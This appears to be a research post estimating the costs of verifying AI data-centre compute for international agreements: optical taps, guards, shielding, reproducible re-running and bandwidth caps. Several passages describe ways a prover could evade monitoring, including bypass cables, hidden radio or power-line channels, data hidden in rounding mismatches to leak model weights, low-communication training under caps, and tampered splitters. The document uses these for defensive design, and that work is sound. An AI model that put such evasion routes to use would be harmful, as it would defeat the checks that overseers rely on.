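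The stock has grown quickly since then. Its computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

These rates give a rough estimate for mid-2026. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, they added about 13 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026:

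21.3 million + 12.8 million ≈ 34 million

The same sales figures imply a stock of about 13 million in mid-2025, and multiplying that by 2.6 also gives about 34 million. The two calculations share most of their inputs, so their agreement is only a consistency check. Still, the January estimate of 15 million is probably less than half the mid-2026 stock.

If sales continued to grow at that rate, the stock would pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, expected 100 million by the end of 2027. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives a slower projection, from about 20 million chips to about 200 million by the end of 2028. With a doubling every nine months, the stock would reach 100 million in spring 2028.

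### The cost for the whole fleet

Dividing each stock by 256 gives the number of units, and multiplying by the cost of parts per unit gives the total.

| | 15 million H100-equivalents | 34 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-GPU units | 58,600 | 133,000 | 390,600 |
| Edge taps | $66 million | $150 million | $0.44 billion |
| Compute-fabric samplers | $1.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $9.8 billion |
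| Storage-fabric taps | $2.1–3.5 billion | $4.6–8.0 billion | $14–23 billion |
| **Total with suitable fibre in place** | **$3.6–5.0 billion** | **$8.1–11 billion** | **$24–34 billion** |
| Replacement optics in both fabrics | $11 billion | $25 billion | $74 billion |
| **Total with replacement optics everywhere** | **$15–16 billion** | **$33–37 billion** | **$98–108 billion** |

Replacing the optics would cost more than all the taps, so the total depends heavily on how many sites already have single-mode fibre. There is no public count of these sites. The last row is an upper limit for this part of the cost because it assumes no site has suitable fibre in either fabric.

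AI companies spend far more than this on construction each year. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle will spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment. The figure for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance is about $102 billion, which brings the total to $866 billion. Taps for 15 million H100-equivalents would cost 0.4% to 0.6% of that total, and taps for 34 million would cost 0.9% to 1.3%.

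Taps for 100 million chips would cost 2.8% to 3.9% of 2026 spending, but companies will buy those chips over several years, and their budgets are rising. chipbriefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* quotes a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI infrastructure investment will exceed $1 trillion a year by 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025.

It is fairer to compare a year's spending with the cost of taps for the chips added in a year. The stock grew by about 21 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. Fitting taps to that many would cost $5 billion to $7 billion, or 0.6% to 0.8% of the $866 billion in annual spending.

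### Why H100-equivalents are an imperfect base

Taps connect to links, so the number of taps needed doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to computing power. A chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 may not have 2.5 times as many links. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips shipped was about 65% higher than in the previous quarter, while their combined computing power had doubled.

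A site full of older chips could need more taps than its computing power suggests, because it takes more of them to match an H100. In Epoch AI's sales table for the first quarter of 2024, about 1.75 million chips add up to 0.92 million H100-equivalents, or about half an H100 each. Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's first Trainium chips each counted for about a fifth of an H100.

The estimate for the future fleet should fall as newer chips come to dominate. AI 2027 splits its forecast growth of 2.25 times a year into 1.35 times from faster chips and 1.65 times from making more chips. If the number of links grew at the same rate as the number of chips, the monitoring cost would grow 1.65 times a year.

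Suppose the average chip in a fleet of 100 million H100-equivalents has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. The fleet would then have 40 million chips, or about 156,000 units, and the taps would cost $9.6 billion to $13.5 billion instead of $24 billion to $34 billion. Newer chips also have faster links, which need more FPGAs and more sensitive receivers. But even if that doubled the cost per unit, the total would be $19 billion to $27 billion.

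Edge traffic may grow faster than H100-equivalents. A second Epoch AI index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work through long, multi-step tasks. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity by this measure grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic speed. The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, but it describes potential output, not measured output. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Nvidia's GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding.

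If output did grow that much faster, each H100-equivalent would send out about 1.8 times as much data as a year before. The edge taps' hundredfold safety margin would easily cover this, but storage costs would rise. At the earlier estimate of €22.5 million per 100,000 GPUs, the drives to keep a year of answers from 15 million GPUs would already cost about €3.4 billion, nearly as much as the taps, unless provers stored the data more efficiently.

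The eight-GPU servers in the worked example also make up a shrinking share of the fleet. Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied about 50% of the world's peak computing power by mid-2026, as *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports, and Google owned roughly a quarter at the end of 2025. Some Blackwell chips are in similar servers, but others are in NVL72 racks. The fleet totals leave out the cost of tapping the links inside those racks or inside Google's pods.

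### Can factories supply the parts?

Cankaya's appendix appears to overstate its component totals by a factor of 6.7. It labels them as totals for 15 million H100-equivalents, or 58,600 units, with one optical circuit switch per unit. But it lists about 390,600 switches, which is the number for 100 million H100-equivalents. The table gives the counts for both stocks, with the production figures that Cankaya collected.

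| Part | For 15 million | For 100 million | Production or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters | 18.8 million | 125 million | China Mobile alone: about 67 million a year in 2025–27 |
| Storage receivers | 3.75 million | 25 million | No figure for receivers; about 42 million signal-processing chips for optical modules in 2024 |
| FPGAs for internal taps | 234,000–410,000 | 1.6–2.7 million | Uncertain, probably low millions a year |
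| Optical circuit switches | 58,600 | 390,600 | About 10,000 in 2023; more than 50,000 forecast for 2029 |
| Replacement transceivers | 37.5 million | 250 million | About 71 million of the 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit types forecast for 2026 |

Cankaya calls switches and single-mode transceivers the most critical bottlenecks and says suppliers already struggle to meet demand for both. Under the corrected counts, both shortages are much less severe. Replacing the optics for 15 million H100-equivalents would take about six months of the transceiver output forecast for 2026, compared with three and a half years under the original counts. The switches would take a little over a year of the output forecast for 2029, compared with nearly eight years. FPGAs are also less of a concern, since the original count could have required a whole year's production.

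Optical switches are still the scarcest part. Making 58,600 of them would take almost six years at the 2023 rate, and new data centres would need more every year. Even if chip sales had stayed at their level in the last quarter of 2025, they would add about 70,000 units a year. Each unit would need a switch, so demand would exceed the 50,000 switches forecast for 2029. If each new chip were worth 2.5 H100s, the requirement would fall to about 28,000 switches a year. If every link had four fibres in each direction and the tap had to read them together, the requirement would quadruple.

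Switches may also cost more than the $10,000 to $15,000 each assumed in the sampler estimate. Cankaya cites one forecast that the switch market will exceed $2.5 billion by 2029 and another of more than 50,000 switches, which together suggest about $50,000 per switch. These forecasts may mostly count switches that connect many inputs to many outputs, while a switch for a tap needs only one output and should be simpler. But if taps had to use $50,000 switches, the compute-fabric samplers for 15 million H100-equivalents would cost $3.5 billion to $3.8 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

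Demand for switches may also bring more factories. Cankaya argues that low demand has limited production more than any basic manufacturing obstacle has, and notes that one research firm raised its market forecast for 2029 by about 40% within a year. An early government order for tens of thousands of switches would give manufacturers a reason to expand. Splitters are less likely to be a problem, although the China Mobile figure doesn't show how many of its splitters have the uneven ratio that a tap needs.

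### A rollout in phases

Cankaya proposes starting monitoring at the edge, adding storage taps over several months or a year, and then extending monitoring to the compute fabric over several years, or faster if the need is urgent. This order starts with the cheapest and most readily available equipment.

For 15 million H100-equivalents, the first phase costs $66 million and needs only about 11,000 FPGAs and 22,500 transceivers. The second phase costs $2.1 billion to $3.5 billion and needs 176,000 to 352,000 FPGAs. One suitable FPGA had a standard lead time of 40 weeks, so finishing this phase within months would require stockpiles or priority orders. The second phase also depends on tests of whether splitters work on these links at full speed. The third phase costs $1.5 billion for the samplers, plus up to $8.8 billion for new optics, and has to wait for the switches.

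If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold a year for two years after the rollout began, about 85% of its computing power would then be in chips bought after the start. Governments could therefore avoid most of the retrofitting by requiring new data centres to have single-mode fibre and space for splitters from the first day. If such a rule had been in place by mid-2026, only the 34 million H100-equivalents already sold would have needed new optics, at a cost of up to $25 billion. Waiting until the stock reached 100 million could raise that to $74 billion.

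### Covering fewer sites

Concentrating chips in large sites would save little on taps but much more on the fixed costs of each site. Fifteen million H100-equivalents would fill 75 sites of 200,000, 1,500 sites of 10,000, or 15,000 sites of 1,000. If running the scheme cost $1 million per site each year, the yearly total would be $75 million, $1.5 billion, or $15 billion, respectively. With the smallest sites, one year of these costs would be at least three times the price of the taps.

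Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024. A monitoring regime could therefore set its threshold high enough to exempt thousands of small operators and still cover a large amount of computing power. But a higher threshold lets a developer keep more chips in an unmonitored site, and gives operators a reason to build several sites just below the limit.

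A threshold based on ownership would also reduce the number of organisations involved. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners held 71% of Cuofano's 21.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 million, so the $3.6 billion to $5.0 billion estimate is roughly the cost of covering those five companies at that date. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million, according to the article that chipbriefing quotes, and taps for those would add $280 million to $390 million. The true figure for China may be higher, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there, about twice those companies' share.

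Exempting chips from internal monitoring would save the most on parts. Edge taps alone cost about $4.40 per H100-equivalent, compared with $240 to $340 for all the taps. For every tenth of a fleet of 15 million H100-equivalents that needed only edge taps, the total would fall by about $350 million to $500 million. Clusters used only to answer users' requests are the obvious candidates for this exemption, provided that the verifier can stop their operators from linking them together for a large training run.

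## What would a working system cost beyond the taps?

For a site like Colossus 1, with 200,000 GPUs and a cost of $9.3 billion, taps at the edge and inside the building would cost $48 million to $67 million in parts. Guards, shielding, storage and a facility for re-running work could add up to about $260 million over five years, or 2.8% of the site's cost. Making the AI workloads exactly repeatable could cost more than all of these together. If this made the workloads take 5% longer, replacing the lost capacity would cost about $465 million.

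These totals are rough because researchers have published estimates for only a few of the items, and because the totals count one euro as one dollar. The cost target has loosened as the proposals have grown from taps to whole monitoring systems. Cankaya's 2026 system overview sets a target below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, whereas the earlier research note on taps set the upper limit at 5%.

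### Guarding the site

A tap records only the traffic that passes through it, so a prover could bypass it with an extra cable, a radio transmitter hidden in a server or signals sent through the power lines. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the people who enter the building, the equipment they touch, the cabling of the taps, the outer perimeter and any suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers. Inspectors would also check random samples of splitters, sensors and seals. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will be enough against a highly capable state in the near future, so the scheme also needs cameras, sensors or guards.

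The shielding does not have to be perfect, because at one kilobit a second a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to hold hidden signals below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. In a separate survey of these leaks, Cankaya estimates that such isolation would cost less than 1% of the data centre's total cost, or up to $93 million for Colossus 1. Suppliers are not ready to provide the equipment at that scale. Manufacturers assemble and test government-grade power-line filters mostly by hand, and Cankaya considers the shielded rooms that governments use for secrets unsuitable for mass deployment.

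No published estimate covers the guards and inspectors, but a rough calculation suggests that five years of staffing would cost about as much as the taps. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. Ten posts would take 50 people, who would cost $7.5 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. If the prover and the verifier each supplied a full team, the total would be $15 million a year. Over five years, one team would cost about $38 million and two would cost $75 million.

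Guarding would be most expensive, relative to a site's value, at small sites. A site with 1,000 GPUs would be worth about $46.5 million at the same cost per GPU, so even a single team would cost 16% of the site's value every year. Small sites would need a cheaper method, such as occasional visits. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if they had access, but these measures would mainly show that the chips had not moved.

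### How does this compare with nuclear inspections?

In recent years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had an annual regular safeguards budget of roughly €150 million to €170 million, plus voluntary contributions. It applies safeguards at about 1,300 facilities and other locations, so the average is around €120,000 per location per year. The guard teams described above would cost about 60 to 120 times as much per site.

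But there would be far fewer large AI sites. Fifteen million H100-equivalents would fit into 75 sites of 200,000 each, and guarding all of them would cost $560 million to $1.1 billion a year. That is about three to seven times the IAEA's safeguards budget, and less than 0.2% of what the largest American and Chinese technology companies plan to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

The comparison fails in several ways:

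- IAEA inspectors visit most sites at intervals and rely on seals and cameras in between. Cankaya's scheme needs continuous physical monitoring.
- The IAEA's average includes many small locations that hold little nuclear material.
- Inspectors can weigh and measure uranium. To check a computation, they need a secure facility and the prover's most valuable data.
- The five states that the nuclear treaty recognises as weapon states accept safeguards only voluntarily and on selected facilities. An AI agreement would have to cover the most powerful states' most important sites.

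The IAEA's budget is therefore better evidence that states will pay for a standing inspectorate than of what an AI inspectorate would cost.

### Storing the evidence

Under Cankaya and colleagues' storage assumptions, the prover's drives for storing a year of traffic would cost €45 million. The verifier's drives for storing 400 petabytes of hashes would cost another €7 million. Neither figure includes servers, electricity or backup copies.

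If the prover kept only the tokens, the drives for a year of answers would cost about €0.9 million. If prompts were 20 times as long as the answers, the drives to store them would cost another €18 million.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The records become evidence only when someone checks them. In Cankaya's design, the check takes place in a sealed facility inside the prover's data centre and has five steps:

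1. The verifier sends in the hashes it has chosen, over a fibre that carries data in one direction only.
2. The prover supplies the original traffic, a record of what it contained and the settings under which the model ran.
3. Computers in the facility check the data against the logged hashes, then run the declared model again and compare the outputs.
4. Software checks whether the work obeyed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
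5. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, both parties receive the same short result.

The facility would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. This triples the hardware, but the parties don't all have to trust the same cluster. The clusters can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation. A small, simple computer gives the chips the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claimed, so a compromised chip cannot just copy it.

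Cankaya suggests that the facility might be as small as three server racks but does not price it. Suppose the verifier makes 3,200 challenges a day, each covering 100 packets. A busy server answers many users at once, so those packets could come from 100 different conversations. If each conversation has 5,000 tokens, the facility has to process:

3,200 × 100 × 5,000 = 1.6 billion tokens a day

One eight-GPU server could do this in about 12 hours at half DeepSeek's published speed for processing prompts. Three such servers, one for each party, would cost about $0.7 million at $31,000 per GPU. If exact re-running were 100 times slower, each party would need about 50 servers, and the total would be $37 million, or 0.4% of the site's cost.

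Checking training is much more expensive, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. In the Meta run described earlier, a step took 98,000 GPUs about 20 seconds, or about 540 GPU-hours. Meta saved the model every 100 steps, so reproducing a randomly chosen step would require repeating about 50 steps on average. That would occupy 400 GPUs for almost three days. Saving more often would shorten the work but increase storage costs.

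Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data, could eventually replace the facility. Cankaya starts from a published test in which one GPU took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Those GPUs are 0.05% of the fleet and would cost about $4.7 million. A model 100 times larger would need 1,000 GPUs, or about $47 million, if the computation per proof kept growing as slowly with model size as it did in the test. Current systems usually reveal the model's architecture, and they cannot yet reproduce the rounding errors of a real AI chip.

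### Why can the same computation give different results?

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

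AI chips add up millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, how the model is divided among chips and how many requests the server is handling together (the batch size). Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

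If a verifier accepted small mismatches, a prover could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even the best published tolerance would let a prover hide about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The operator can get exact matches either by using software that always adds in the same order, whatever the batch size, or by letting the order vary and recording what determined it. According to Cankaya, the record must include the chip type, the exact model weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number.

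### How much slower is reproducible computing?

Measurements of the first approach vary widely. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, timed a small model producing 1,000 short answers on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds. Their first fixed-order version took 55 seconds, and an improved version, which they had made little effort to optimise, took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

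Later figures are much lower. Thinking Machines reportedly now puts the overhead at about 5% in its own training runs. DeepSeek released fixed-order software with its V4 model in 2026 and describes the overhead as minimal, though Cankaya and colleagues qualify that claim with "supposedly". Both companies have their own reason to want repeatable results, which make training more stable.

Cankaya argues for the second approach in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. The paper reports that two widely used software packages already give repeatable results without settings that slow them down, if the verifier has the right records. The exception is a type of operation in which parallel calculations update the same number in an unpredictable order. Cankaya has demonstrated exact re-running on a four-billion-parameter model, far smaller than a frontier model, and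 has not yet optimised the re-running software.

Small slowdowns matter because computing hardware is much more expensive than monitoring equipment. If computations take 5% longer, an operator needs about 5% more capacity to do the same amount of work. For a 256-GPU unit costing $12 million, that is $600,000, at least seven times the price of the unit's internal taps. A slowdown of 0.5% to 0.7% would cost as much as the taps. At the 60% slowdown measured in 2025, the extra capacity would cost over $7 million per unit, which governments and companies would probably not accept.

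*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to avoid requiring exact matches. The verifier measures how well an approved computation predicts each output, and the unpredicted part sets a limit on how much data the prover could have hidden. This would burden operators less but leave some room for leaks.

### Would the burden fall on everyone?

In the online discussion of Cankaya's overview, one critic said that exact re-running demands much more than the draft implied, because every layer of software has to be repeatable at once. Chip makers keep much of that software closed, and any update could break repeatability, so operators would have to freeze their software or keep testing it indefinitely. The critic argued that this burden would fall on honest and dishonest work alike, and would encourage everyone to move serious work to unmonitored chips.

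Cankaya replied that models that answer users already normally give repeatable results under fixed conditions, and that anyone can test this by running the same job several times. Chip makers would need to reveal very little about their software, mainly the order in which it adds numbers. The critic accepted this for answering users but not for training, where repeatability is not the default and cheap spot checks are harder.

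The reply is convincing for the work of answering users, where companies already run such software in production. For training, too little evidence has been published to settle the matter. Cankaya suggests starting with the work of answering users and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. That would keep early costs down but postpone verification of training, which many proposed treaties would limit.

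Critics also pointed to the cost of false alarms. A mismatch could come from cheating, a faulty memory chip or a mistake by the checking software. If 75 large sites each ran 3,200 checks a day, they would produce 240,000 checks a day. If only one honest check in 10,000 failed, investigators would face 24 false alarms a day. They might start to dismiss mismatches as glitches, which a cheat could exploit. Cankaya agrees that the parties need to settle on a procedure for investigations but doesn't specify one, and nobody has estimated what the investigations would cost.

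### Failures and downtime

At $100,000 a day for each 256-GPU unit, the whole site would earn $78 million a day. If an edge failure cut off every unit, the site would lose $885,000, the price of a full set of edge taps, in about 16 minutes. A second set is therefore worth buying as a backup, although it also has to take over without leaving a gap in the record.

AI clusters already fail often. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's figure of one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day, or one every eight days in each unit. Operators have learned to work around these failures, but nobody has published a failure rate for a complete monitoring device.

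Some optional checks would cause planned downtime. A verifier could order a unit to fill its memory with random data, which erases anything hidden there. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives. A 30-minute wipe every week would cost about $108,000 a year per unit in lost revenue, which is more than the unit's internal taps would cost.

### Development and supply chains

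Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would need a small team for a few months. That would cost roughly $250,000 to $750,000 if four to six engineers worked for three to six months at $250,000 a year each. The most optimistic estimate that the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported is that a complete system would take two years and tens of millions of dollars. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that verification in data centres could be possible "within a few years" with serious effort.

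Cankaya wants faster deployment, in weeks or months, using parts already on the market. But the overview also lists basic open questions, including how to install the taps securely, how to power them and how a device should raise an alarm that a hostile state cannot suppress.

No estimate exists of the cost of securing the supply chain. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture without adding or moving any circuits, which makes the change nearly impossible to see even under an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and Cankaya reports that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Giving each side its own processors avoids the need for chips that both trust, but duplicate hardware then makes up much of the cost of distrust.

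Both sides would still have to inspect the shared optical parts. A site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 250,000 internal splitters. If 0.1% of them had been altered, examining 3,000 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered splitter. At an assumed $500 per laboratory examination, that would cost $1.5 million. A saboteur who altered only a few splitters would probably escape detection, so the guards would have to control access to the cables.

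### Known, estimated and unpriced costs

The table covers a site with 200,000 GPUs that cost $9.3 billion. "Known" means the cost is based on published part prices, although the quantities are estimates.

| Item | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Edge and internal taps, with suitable fibre in place | $48–67 million | Known |
| Spare set of edge taps | $0.9 million | Known |
| Prover's drives for one year of traffic | €45 million; far less with better data management | Known |
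| Verifier's drives for one year of hashes | €7 million | Known |
| Shielding, power filters and jamming | Under $93 million | Estimated by Cankaya |
| Guards and inspectors | $7.5–15 million a year | Estimated from assumed staffing |
| Facility to re-run answers to users | $0.7–37 million | Estimated from assumed workload |
| Inspection of a sample of splitters | $1.5 million | Estimated from an assumed price |
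| Extra capacity if reproducible work takes 5% longer | $465 million | Estimated from a reported overhead |
| Demonstration device (one-off, shared by all sites) | $0.25–0.75 million | Estimated from assumed salaries |
| Development up to the start of production (one-off, shared by all sites) | Tens of millions of dollars | Optimistic expert opinion |
| Re-running samples of training | No estimate found | Unpriced |
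| Installation, tamper-evident seals and cameras | No estimate found | Unpriced |
| Investigation of false alarms | No estimate found | Unpriced |
| Outages caused by monitoring equipment | No estimate found | Unpriced |
| Secure manufacture and delivery of the devices | No estimate found | Unpriced |

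## Is limiting bandwidth cheaper than recording traffic?

Limiting bandwidth is probably much cheaper than recording traffic and re-running samples of it, but it proves less. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, devices that cap the traffic leaving each group of chips would cost roughly $5 million to $16 million in parts, at the prices Cankaya assumes for taps. A full set of taps would cost $48 million to $67 million. With a cap, operators also avoid the cost of making their computations exactly repeatable, which could be several times larger. These savings depend on services running at nearly full speed under the cap, and the main published test used only four GPUs.

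### How a cap separates training from answering users

In a large training run, many copies of a model work on different data. After each step they exchange gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Copies that answer users don't have to exchange gradients, because one user's answer doesn't depend on another's. A verifier could therefore divide a data centre into groups that are each big enough to run one model, leave the connections inside each group at full speed, and cap the traffic between each group and everything else.

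Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, use the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, one update is:

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes

The table shows how long a group of 72 GPUs would take to send that update at different speeds, and how long 10,000 updates would take one after another.

| Connection out of the group | Speed | One update | 10,000 updates |
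|---|---|---|---|
| A 400 Gb/s link for every GPU | 3.6 terabytes a second | 0.4 seconds | 1 hour |
| A single 400 Gb/s link | 50 gigabytes a second | 27 seconds | 3 days |
| Capped at 1 Gb/s | 125 megabytes a second | 3 hours | 3.4 years |
| Capped at 8 Mb/s | 1 megabyte a second | 16 days | 425 years |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as answering users. For answering users, they assume that each GPU handles up to 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 megabytes a second for 72 GPUs.

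Even so, the tightest cap in the table would be slightly too low for that group. It would be much too low if the group sent each token in its own 250-byte message, as in Cankaya's edge estimate. At 1,500 tokens a second per GPU, those messages would total 27 megabytes a second. An operator could avoid this by adding the labels and formatting outside the group.

### From the 2024 proposals to the first tests

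Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as the "Fixed Set", a small set of chips that have fast connections to one another but cannot easily be networked with other chips. Scher and Thiergart developed the theory later that year and suggested tentative limits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also identifies the fast links between accelerators as an important point for verification and enforcement.

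Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real chips for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. They rented two Microsoft Azure servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, connected them with a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, and measured the traffic between them during training and inference. Scher supervised the project, so the test is not independent of the 2024 proposal.

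| Work | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Mixtral model | 2–3 gigabytes a second on average |
| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second, with almost nothing in between |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Generating short videos | Wan2.2 | Below 1 megabyte a second, with longer gaps than for images |
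| Answering in text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kilobytes a second on average |

In low-communication training, each server works alone for many steps between exchanges of updates. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts during exchanges still stood out clearly from the traffic of ordinary answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose an alarm at 1 megabyte a second and a backup alarm at 2 gigabytes in an hour. The 1-megabyte-a-second threshold could also serve as a hard cap on bandwidth.

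They did not report how much a cap slowed this work, but their traffic figures allow a rough estimate. Sending 10 terabytes takes about 83 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second and 116 days at 1 megabyte a second, which is 2,000 times as long. At the slower rate, the 100 gigabytes from the low-communication run would take about 28 hours, only 20 times as long as the 83 minutes. The test therefore suggests that an alarm can easily spot this low-communication method, but that a cap alone would slow it about a hundred times less than ordinary training.

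Text, image and video generation should not slow down, since each stayed below the cap, but loading the model would be slow. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so loading it at 1 megabyte a second would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts or first sending the model to a server that the verifier trusts, so that the server can confirm the model is approved.

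The test was far from realistic. Production systems spread one model over dozens of GPUs, and connections inside these two servers were about 20 times slower than those in a well-equipped cluster. The monitoring software ran on the prover's own machines, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". A company could use it voluntarily to build confidence, but a treaty would need secure hardware.

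Amodo Design has built a hardware prototype. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it uses data processing units (DPUs), which are programmable network cards, to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. They describe the work as a success but report no bandwidth or slowdown figures.

Limiting traffic may need less equipment than recording it, because a limiter only has to count data and hold back the excess. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, whose figures are for hashing rather than limiting, reports that a DPU hashed at most about 162 Gb/s, well short of the link's 400 Gb/s capacity. A 32-core server could keep up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but this approach would need roughly one server per link. A card that is too slow to hash the traffic might still be able to limit it. Amodo has a commercial interest in these methods. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*,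 Milton discloses running the company and "talking our own book".

### Lucid Computing's traffic shaper

The most detailed proposal comes from Lucid Computing, a company that sells verification technology. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* sets out a design with four parts:

- The operator divides the site into "pods", each just large enough to run the biggest model currently allowed. The example is one 72-GPU Nvidia NVL72 rack.
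- A traffic shaper caps each pod at 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute.
- A router sends each user's request to a random pod, so pods cannot easily pass data to one another.
- Cameras, enclosures and spot inspections guard against undeclared connections.

Lucid claims that these measures would multiply the computing time for a forbidden training run by at least 350, and probably by 1,000 to 10,000. The example run trains a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times Lucid's estimate for a current frontier model.

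The lower figure comes from a chain of assumptions. Without a cap, each pod could train on about 12,000 tokens a second. The model would be too big for one pod and would have to be spread across at least 16, even if the developer used each pod's slower memory too. Each token's intermediate results would cross 15 boundaries on the way through the model and 15 on the way back, with about 32 kilobytes of data each time:

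12,000 × 30 × 32 kilobytes ≈ 11.8 gigabytes a second

The cap allows 0.125 gigabytes a second, so the run would take about 94 times as long. Random routing would deliver only about one message in 16 to a pod that could use it, which raises the slowdown to about 1,500 times. Lucid then assumes that the developer could compress the data fourfold, which reduces the slowdown to about 370 times.

Lucid's reference run would take 69 million GPU-hours without restrictions. At $2 to $4 an hour, that would cost about $140 million to $280 million. With a 370-fold penalty, the run would cost $50 billion to $100 billion and take 720,000 GPUs about four years.

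An AI system produced this analysis, as Lucid states, and Lucid had neither built nor attacked the design when it published the claim. The result is also sensitive to the assumptions:

- Raising the cap to 10 Gb/s would cut the penalty by a factor of ten.
- Two further advances that Lucid considers unproven would reduce the penalty to about 140 times.
- If the random routing failed, the penalty could fall to about 25 times. The run would then cost $3.5 billion to $7 billion, which a large company or state could afford. Lucid therefore wants auditors to control which pods each router serves.
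- The penalty would be smaller for a model only twice the current size, and the analysis doesn't cover models that fit inside one pod.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the company's plan to test a traffic shaper in an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid its plan and publish the results even if the system fails. The results would be much better evidence than the current estimate. But the first test covers only two servers with eight H100s each, too few to fill one 72-GPU pod, and Lucid acknowledges that scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is unsolved.

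### What would limits cost compared with taps?

Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a software limiter to require a couple of person-weeks of engineering and no new equipment. That estimate applies only if the verifier trusts the operator.

None of these proposals gives a price for secure limiters, but Cankaya's $5,900 set of parts for an edge tap provides a rough guide. A site with 200,000 GPUs would need 2,778 sets for groups of 72, costing $16.4 million, or 782 sets for groups of 256, costing $4.6 million. Simpler parts might be enough for a 1 Gb/s connection. If each side insisted on its own limiter, with the two installed in series, the cost would double. Larger groups need fewer limiters, but each group can hold a larger model, so more training could take place inside it.

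The table compares this with the earlier estimates for taps at a site that cost $9.3 billion.

| Item | Bandwidth limits | Taps with re-running |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | $5–16 million, or double with one from each side | $48–67 million |
| Drives for a year of evidence | Very few | About €52 million |
| Facility for re-running answers | None | $0.7–37 million |
| Extra capacity for reproducible work | None | $465 million if work takes 5% longer |
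| Existing fast links between groups | Mostly unusable | Still usable |
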